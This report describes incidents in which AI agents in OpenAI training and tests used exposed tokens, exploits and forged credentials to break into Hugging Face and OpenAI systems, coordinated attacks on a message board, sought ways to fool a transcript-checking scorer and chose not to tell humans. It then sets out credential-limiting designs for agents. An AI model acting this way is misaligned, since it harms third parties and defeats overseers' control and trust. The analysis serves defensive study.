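OpenAI describes the attack as cheating by agents that tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but conclude that most were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had found it. They aimed to find records on Hugging Face showing how this check worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking anyone.

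The researchers looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
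| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to get information about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or records. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the researchers didn't have time to check its work in detail. The two leading motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. OpenAI and the researchers may therefore disagree less than it appears from their summaries.

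The difference still matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had been looking only for solutions, OpenAI could have removed their reason to search by keeping all solutions off outside websites. That would have helped much less if they were trying to understand the scorer, because almost any system connected with the test might have seemed worth searching.

The third motive, expressed by two-thirds of these agents, was a general interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, apart from any particular file they hoped to open. An agent that isn't sure what it needs has a reason to collect every credential it finds, as a human intruder does.

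### What the agents knew, and what they left alone

The agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such remarks rarely changed what an agent did. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. One agent that found exposed credentials decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

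A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided against doing either, but it kept using other credentials it had no right to use.

Agents also left one useful credential unused. The machine they had taken over at Modal had access to an email account, and one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the message board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning deceiving a person to get access. The agents' limits were inconsistent, since they had already broken into the machine that held the email credentials. But this case and the key that could delete machines show that an agent can have much more access than it uses.

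### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Getting in | Widening access | Agents involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May: missing protein file | Exposed token | None reported | One; total number of runs not disclosed |
| 26 May: another missing file | Six exposed tokens | Created a repository and web relays with the tokens | Not disclosed |
| Date not disclosed: time of a post | Browser supplied for the task | Administrator rights that the browser already had | One; total number of runs not disclosed |
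| 26 June: package store | Granted login | Exploit, then an administrator's token | Not disclosed |
| 9–13 July: Hugging Face | Exploits, using datasets uploaded with exposed tokens | Harvested credentials, a forged credential and repeated exploits | About 700 of tens of thousands |
| 13 and 19 July: OpenAI's own systems | Access to the package store as part of the test | Exploits, forged administrator's tokens and harvested credentials | Not disclosed |

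All six incidents come from one company, OpenAI, and five rest largely on its own account. The outside researchers looked at almost nothing that happened before 7 July and nothing that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

How training produced this behaviour was outside the scope of their report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI's review suggests that they did, but nobody outside the company has published a check of that finding.

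### How often agents do this

The July figures come closest to a rate. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be about 2% of them. About 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board took part, as did over 90% of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was growing. An agent's chance of taking part therefore depended heavily on whether it had contact with the others.

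For estimating how often such breaches happen, the 700 agents in July are also closer to one observation than to 700, because they didn't act independently. One agent found the tokens and uploaded the first dataset. Another repeated its method and posted the instructions, and hundreds then followed. If the first agent had failed, the count might have been close to zero.

The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and no filters against hacking, and most ran on a model trained for persistence. After the breach, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments that repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products. In some of them, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in this result. The result also comes from a hacking test, so it doesn't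 show how often an office agent would use a password it found in a script.

The training incidents in May are closer to that situation, because an agent there faced an everyday obstacle and happened to have a credential within reach. But OpenAI doesn't report how many agents hit similar obstacles and gave up, or saw an exposed token and ignored it. The coding agent that carried on with a paid key after using up its allowance would be a case from ordinary use, but nobody has verified the story. These incidents show that agents sometimes widen their access with credentials nobody gave them, but we can't tell from them whether this happens in one office task in a hundred or one in a million.

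The count of known incidents is probably too low as well. OpenAI published the May incidents only after the July breach led it to search millions of old transcripts. A company that never searched its agents' records could easily miss an agent that used a stranger's token once and then finished its task.

The incidents also only partly support the argument that an agent's skill at exploits need not limit the harm it can do. The worst damage in July depended on exploits that a weaker model might not have found. Even without them, the agents would have had the exposed tokens, which let them change things in other people's Hugging Face accounts. An agent with little hacking skill could have used those tokens to replace a dataset that other people downloaded and trusted. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, but the tokens would have let them do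 so, so the agents' own behavior prevented that harm.

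## How to limit the credentials of AI agents

A company can rely less on an agent's good behaviour by giving the agent credentials with narrower access. The company also has to decide whose identity the agent uses.

### Borrowed and separate identities

An agent that runs in Marta's session or logs in with her password uses her identity, so the file server can't distinguish its requests from hers. The company can instead give the agent its own identity, plus a record of whom it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first design impersonation and the second delegation.

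| | Borrowed identity | Separate identity with a record of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Marta's, unless a token narrows them | The agent's own, which a service can also limit to what Marta may do |
| Logs | Marta opened the file | The invoice agent opened the file for Marta |
| Revocation | Cancelling Marta's sessions interrupts her work too | The company can disable the agent and leave Marta's account alone |

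Recording which user an agent is acting for matters most when a whole company shares one agent. A service that checks only the agent's identity could let Marta learn what is in the salary file, but one that also checks Marta's identity can refuse.

Separate identities also make it easier to tell who did what. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents running commands as their users undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action. If a payment goes missing, Marta may be unable to show that the agent made it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them.

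An agent with a separate identity doesn't necessarily have less access than one with a borrowed identity, though. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can have a limited scope or lifetime, or work only once. An agent with its own administrator account could do far more damage than one that borrows Marta's identity for a single folder.

### Exchanging two tokens for a narrower one

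RFC 8693 describes how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one. Suppose Marta can read 10,000 files on the company's file server and wants the agent to check 12 invoices:

1. Marta logs in, and the agent receives a token that names her. The token can include an entry called "may_act", which identifies the agent as a program allowed to act for her.
2. The agent gets a second token, which names the agent itself.
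3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, the service that issues the company's tokens. Marta's is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token. The request also names the file server and asks for permission to read the 12 invoices.
4. The authorisation server checks both tokens and applies the company's rules on what the agent may do for Marta.
5. It issues a new token, with Marta as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token works only at the file server, covers the 12 invoices and expires after 15 minutes.
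6. The agent presents the new token to the file server, which opens those invoices and refuses the other 9,988 files.

If the agent leaves out its own token in step 3, it can only impersonate Marta, and the file server's log will show Marta but not the agent.

The standard allows a narrower token in step 5 but doesn't require one, so the narrowing depends on the company's rules. The standard also lets each service define its own permissions. Many services offer only broad ones, such as "read files", which can't limit access to 12 invoices. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions, but the file server would have to support it.

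The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid. If Marta's token opened the file server directly, the agent could ignore the narrow token and use hers. In the standard's example of delegation, the user's token is addressed to the authorisation server, so other services should reject it. The agent could still use it to request more tokens, so its access depends on the rules in step 4. With a new token every 15 minutes, each for 12 different files, the agent could open 384 files in an eight-hour day. A rule that ties each request to an invoice awaiting payment would prevent most of this access.

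Revocation has a similar gap. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange doesn't tightly link the old tokens to the new one, so cancelling Marta's token doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's. Unless the company builds that link itself, the agent may keep its access for up to 15 minutes.

### Credentials that holders can narrow themselves

A large task may involve several agents. If the invoice agent gives each of 12 helpers one invoice to check, it could request 12 more tokens from the authorisation server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a kind of credential for cloud services, called a macaroon. With a macaroon, the invoice agent could make the narrower credentials itself.

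The construction in *Macaroons* is a chain of message authentication codes. Such a code is a short value that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key, and nobody can feasibly calculate it without the key. The file server starts the chain with a key K that it never shares, and each restriction adds a link:

- t₀ = MAC(K, identifier)
- t₁ = MAC(t₀, "invoice 7 only")
- t₂ = MAC(t₁, "until 10:15")

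The invoice agent gives its helper the identifier, the two restrictions and t₂, but keeps t₀ and t₁. The helper can add another restriction by using t₂ as the next key. It can't remove the time limit, because it would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. When the helper presents the macaroon, the file server recalculates the chain from K, compares the result with the value the helper sent, and checks that every restriction holds.

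The helper also can't extend its access by adding a later time limit. The earliest expiry applies, as Madden (2024) explains in describing how to combine macaroons with OAuth.

A restriction can also require proof from a third party. In an example by Soabits (2014), Alice has given Bob access to her pictures on a photo service, and Bob passes on access to one picture on condition that the recipient is Cecilia. Cecilia gets a second macaroon that proves her Twitter identity and presents both macaroons together, which lets her see that picture but none of the others.

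Macaroons let an agent hand over access without a request to the authorisation server each time, but the company loses a chance to record or refuse the handover. The company also has to trust each agent to add the right restrictions. A careless or misled agent can pass on its own macaroon unchanged, with all its access. The lack of a standard, which Madden lists as a reason not to use macaroons, matters for a company whose agents work with many outside services.

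### Brokers that keep the secret

A broker is a program that holds a credential and uses it on an agent's behalf. When the invoice agent needs a courier to return some goods, it sends the broker an order number. The broker checks that the order exists, logs in to the courier's website with the company's password, books the collection and returns the tracking number. The agent never sees the password, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing it.

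Project Navi, a company that commented on NIST's plans for agent identity, proposes a stricter version for agents that write software. This design puts the agent, the broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions in three separate containers (closed-off environments on a computer). It treats the agent as untrusted and lets a person approve its requests.

The agent can do whatever the broker allows, so the broker's rules matter as much as keeping its credentials secret. A broker that serves many agents also holds many credentials in one place, so a flaw in it could expose them all.

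### Three ways an agent can still do harm

| Design | Misuse within the granted access | Another credential nearby | A tool with stronger rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity | Anything Marta can do | No protection | No protection |
| Exchanged token | Affects only the 12 invoices | Helps only by keeping other files closed | Helps if the tool keeps to the same limits |
| Macaroon | Affects only what its restrictions allow | Helps only by keeping other files closed | Helps if the tool passes the restrictions on |
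| Broker | Can refuse individual calls | Hides its own secrets but no others | Is such a tool itself, so its rules decide |

If an agent is allowed to read only 12 invoices but can send data out, it can still copy them to an outsider within seconds, so a 15-minute limit doesn't prevent the theft. A list of approved destinations may not prevent it either, as Mandiant's test with the GitHub account showed.

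A broker has an advantage here because it can count and compare calls. A broker with a $500 limit would have stopped the runaway accounting agent that Help Net Security describes after about 150 of its 15,000 calls. It couldn't have determined whether any single call was sensible, since the agent presumably had permission to make each one.

Finding another credential is harder to prevent. If five of the 10,000 files contain passwords and the agent's 12 files are a random selection, the chance that it can read at least one of the five is about 0.6%, compared with 100% if it can read everything Marta can. But this calculation covers only the file server. If the agent runs in Marta's session on her laptop, it can also read the script with the maintenance password, whatever the token allows. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use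 them to gain more rights.

The company therefore has to remove such credentials or run the agent where it can't read them. NIST suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A container with only the 12 invoices and the narrow token would keep the agent from reaching Marta's script. It would offer much less protection if someone connected her whole home directory to it for convenience. The company can check the result with the reachable-access calculation.

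A tool can also undo these limits. Suppose the agent can read 12 invoices but calls a search tool that logs in to the file server as an administrator. If the tool doesn't check whose request it is handling, the agent can use it to get the salary file. The tool could instead exchange the agent's token for a new one that still names Marta and the agent, and use that to log in to the file server. The file server would then apply the agent's narrow limits to the tool's request.

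### Why short lifetimes mostly stop thieves

If a token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it at a random moment has seven and a half minutes to use it on average. The agent can keep working all day by requesting a new token every 15 minutes. If the company also binds the token to a private key that the agent holds, the thief needs that key too.

An agent misled by an attacker still legitimately holds its credentials. It can renew its tokens and sign with its key, so short-lived tokens and signature requirements do not stop it from carrying out the attacker's instructions. Nor do they stop an agent that makes a mistake or decides to exceed its task.

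Short token lifetimes can restrain the agent if the authorisation server decides at each renewal whether to issue a new token, instead of renewing automatically. The server might refuse once Marta has marked the invoices as checked, or after someone reports strange behaviour.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own authorisation rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. This suggests that the protocol's rules affect a lot of software, although downloads don't measure the number of users or agents, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly.

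The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026 revision) requires an agent to name the tool for which it wants a token, and requires the tool to reject tokens that weren't issued for it. The tool also may not forward the agent's token to another service. If it needs to call an order database, for example, it must use a separate token from the database's authorisation server.

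These rules stop a malicious tool from reusing an agent's token at any service that checks whether the token was issued for it. But they don't specify whose rights the tool should have at the order database, so a tool can follow the ban on forwarding tokens and still log in there as an administrator.

In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, the software developer peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version banned forwarding without offering a standard way for tools to log in to other services, and that even official tools couldn't follow the advice. Under the 2026 text, a tool may act as an ordinary OAuth application when it connects to another service. This gives developers a recognised method, but each service still has to support it.

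The rules also leave large gaps by design. Authorisation is optional under the Model Context Protocol. Tools that communicate with the agent through a local channel should take their credentials from their environment, such as settings in the user's session, and an agent running in that session may be able to read the same settings. Short-lived tokens are recommended but not required.

Permissions can also build up during a task. If the agent's token doesn't cover a request, the tool can reply with the permissions the request needs, and the agent can ask for a new token. The protocol recommends that the agent include its earlier permissions in that request, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that reads invoices, then drafts payments, then updates supplier records may therefore end up with permission to do all three. Starting each task with a fresh token would keep these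 permissions from carrying over to the next task.

Companies can manage which tools their employees connect. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, from the Model Context Protocol project, describes an extension that lets a company's IT department set access rules through its identity provider. Previously, each employee approved each tool separately. The project declared the extension stable in 2026. With it, the IT department can cut off a tool from one place, but it still has to choose narrow permissions.

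### Standards for agent identity

Under RFC 8693, a token can record a chain of agents as well as a single one. If Marta's invoice agent hands a job to a currency agent, the new token can name the currency agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one. But the earlier names are only for information. A service must ignore them when it decides whether to grant access, so it can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it two steps before.

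Two proposals from 2026 try to make these records more useful. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and neither is a standard yet. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to describe delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to show what type of actor each one is. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking the whole chain. It offers six versions, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether the service can verify it.

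NIST is working on guidance for companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments in February on a project that would demonstrate existing standards with commercially available products. The project would begin with agents that companies run themselves and leave out unknown agents from outside, which are harder to control. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, announces a summary of these comments and invites more in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), so the detailed guide it plans may still be some way off.

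NIST also asked a broader question about securing agents. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, replied with *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the Foundation among several organisations that support verifiable identities for agents, limited permissions and very fast revocation. Okta and Cloudflare, which sell products that manage access, are also on the list. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the measures work, but it makes adoption more likely.

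The Foundation has also produced AuthZEN, a standard way for services to query a separate system about whether to allow a request. A company could write one rule for the invoice agent and apply it at the file server, the order database and the mail system, if all three support AuthZEN.

### Measuring excess permissions

A company can estimate how much unnecessary access its agents have by comparing the permissions it granted with those they used. If an agent has 200 permissions and uses 30 in three months, 170 went unused. Some of these may still be necessary, such as those for year-end accounting. The comparison can also miss excess access, because permission to read a whole server counts as used even if the agent reads only one folder.

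Neither Token Security's research nor Netwrix's supports an estimate of the share of agents' permissions that companies could safely remove. Token Security comes closer. It found that 65% of the AI chatbots it studied had never been used since their creation, which means they had needed none of their access. But it counted agents rather than permissions, so it can't show how much unnecessary access the other 35% had. Netwrix's review of 14 AI tools looked at where they store credentials, not how much access they need.

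### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

People use agents partly to avoid planning every step in advance, which makes it hard to list the access an agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the least necessary privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Limiting the agent to a list of documents could often interrupt its work. Suppose each invoice has a 5% chance of referring to a document that isn't on the list, such as an old credit note. In a task with 12 invoices, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Nearly half of these tasks would then stop until someone approved more access, and Marta might decide that it was quicker to check the invoices herself.

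SpruceID, a digital identity company, replies that an agent can ask for more access when it needs it. It suggests sending the request to a person or another authorised agent, with enough detail for them to decide without having followed the task. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly argues for MCP's method of adding permissions, since long tasks may need more access as new information comes in.

This works only if people read the requests, and users who get too many learn to click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this risk to attacks in which an intruder sends login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. As one remedy, NIST mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves before the agent begins. The company could also let the authorisation server approve predictable requests, such as any credit note for one of the 12 invoices, and ask Marta only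 about the rest.

Some evidence on the trade-off comes from people's accounts on an office network. Dunagan and colleagues rejected about four in five of the access cuts that Heat-ray proposed, which supports the worry that many restrictions get in the way of work. Yet the remaining cuts eliminated nearly all the starting points in their graph from which an intruder could spread widely. If agents' access has a similar structure, a company could get much of the protection from a minority of the possible restrictions. But agents may need a less predictable range of files than employees do.

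The theft of METR's key provides a smaller piece of evidence from real use. The researcher could run agents without access to METR's most sensitive material, so agents could still be useful under that restriction, at least for that work.

Refusing an agent access can also lead it to try credentials it wasn't given, which employees rarely do on this scale. When one of OpenAI's agents couldn't open a protein file in May, it searched Hugging Face with a stranger's token. An invoice agent that can't open a credit note might try the maintenance password in Marta's script. Narrow permissions are safer when the agent has a quick way to request more access and can't read the password in the meantime.
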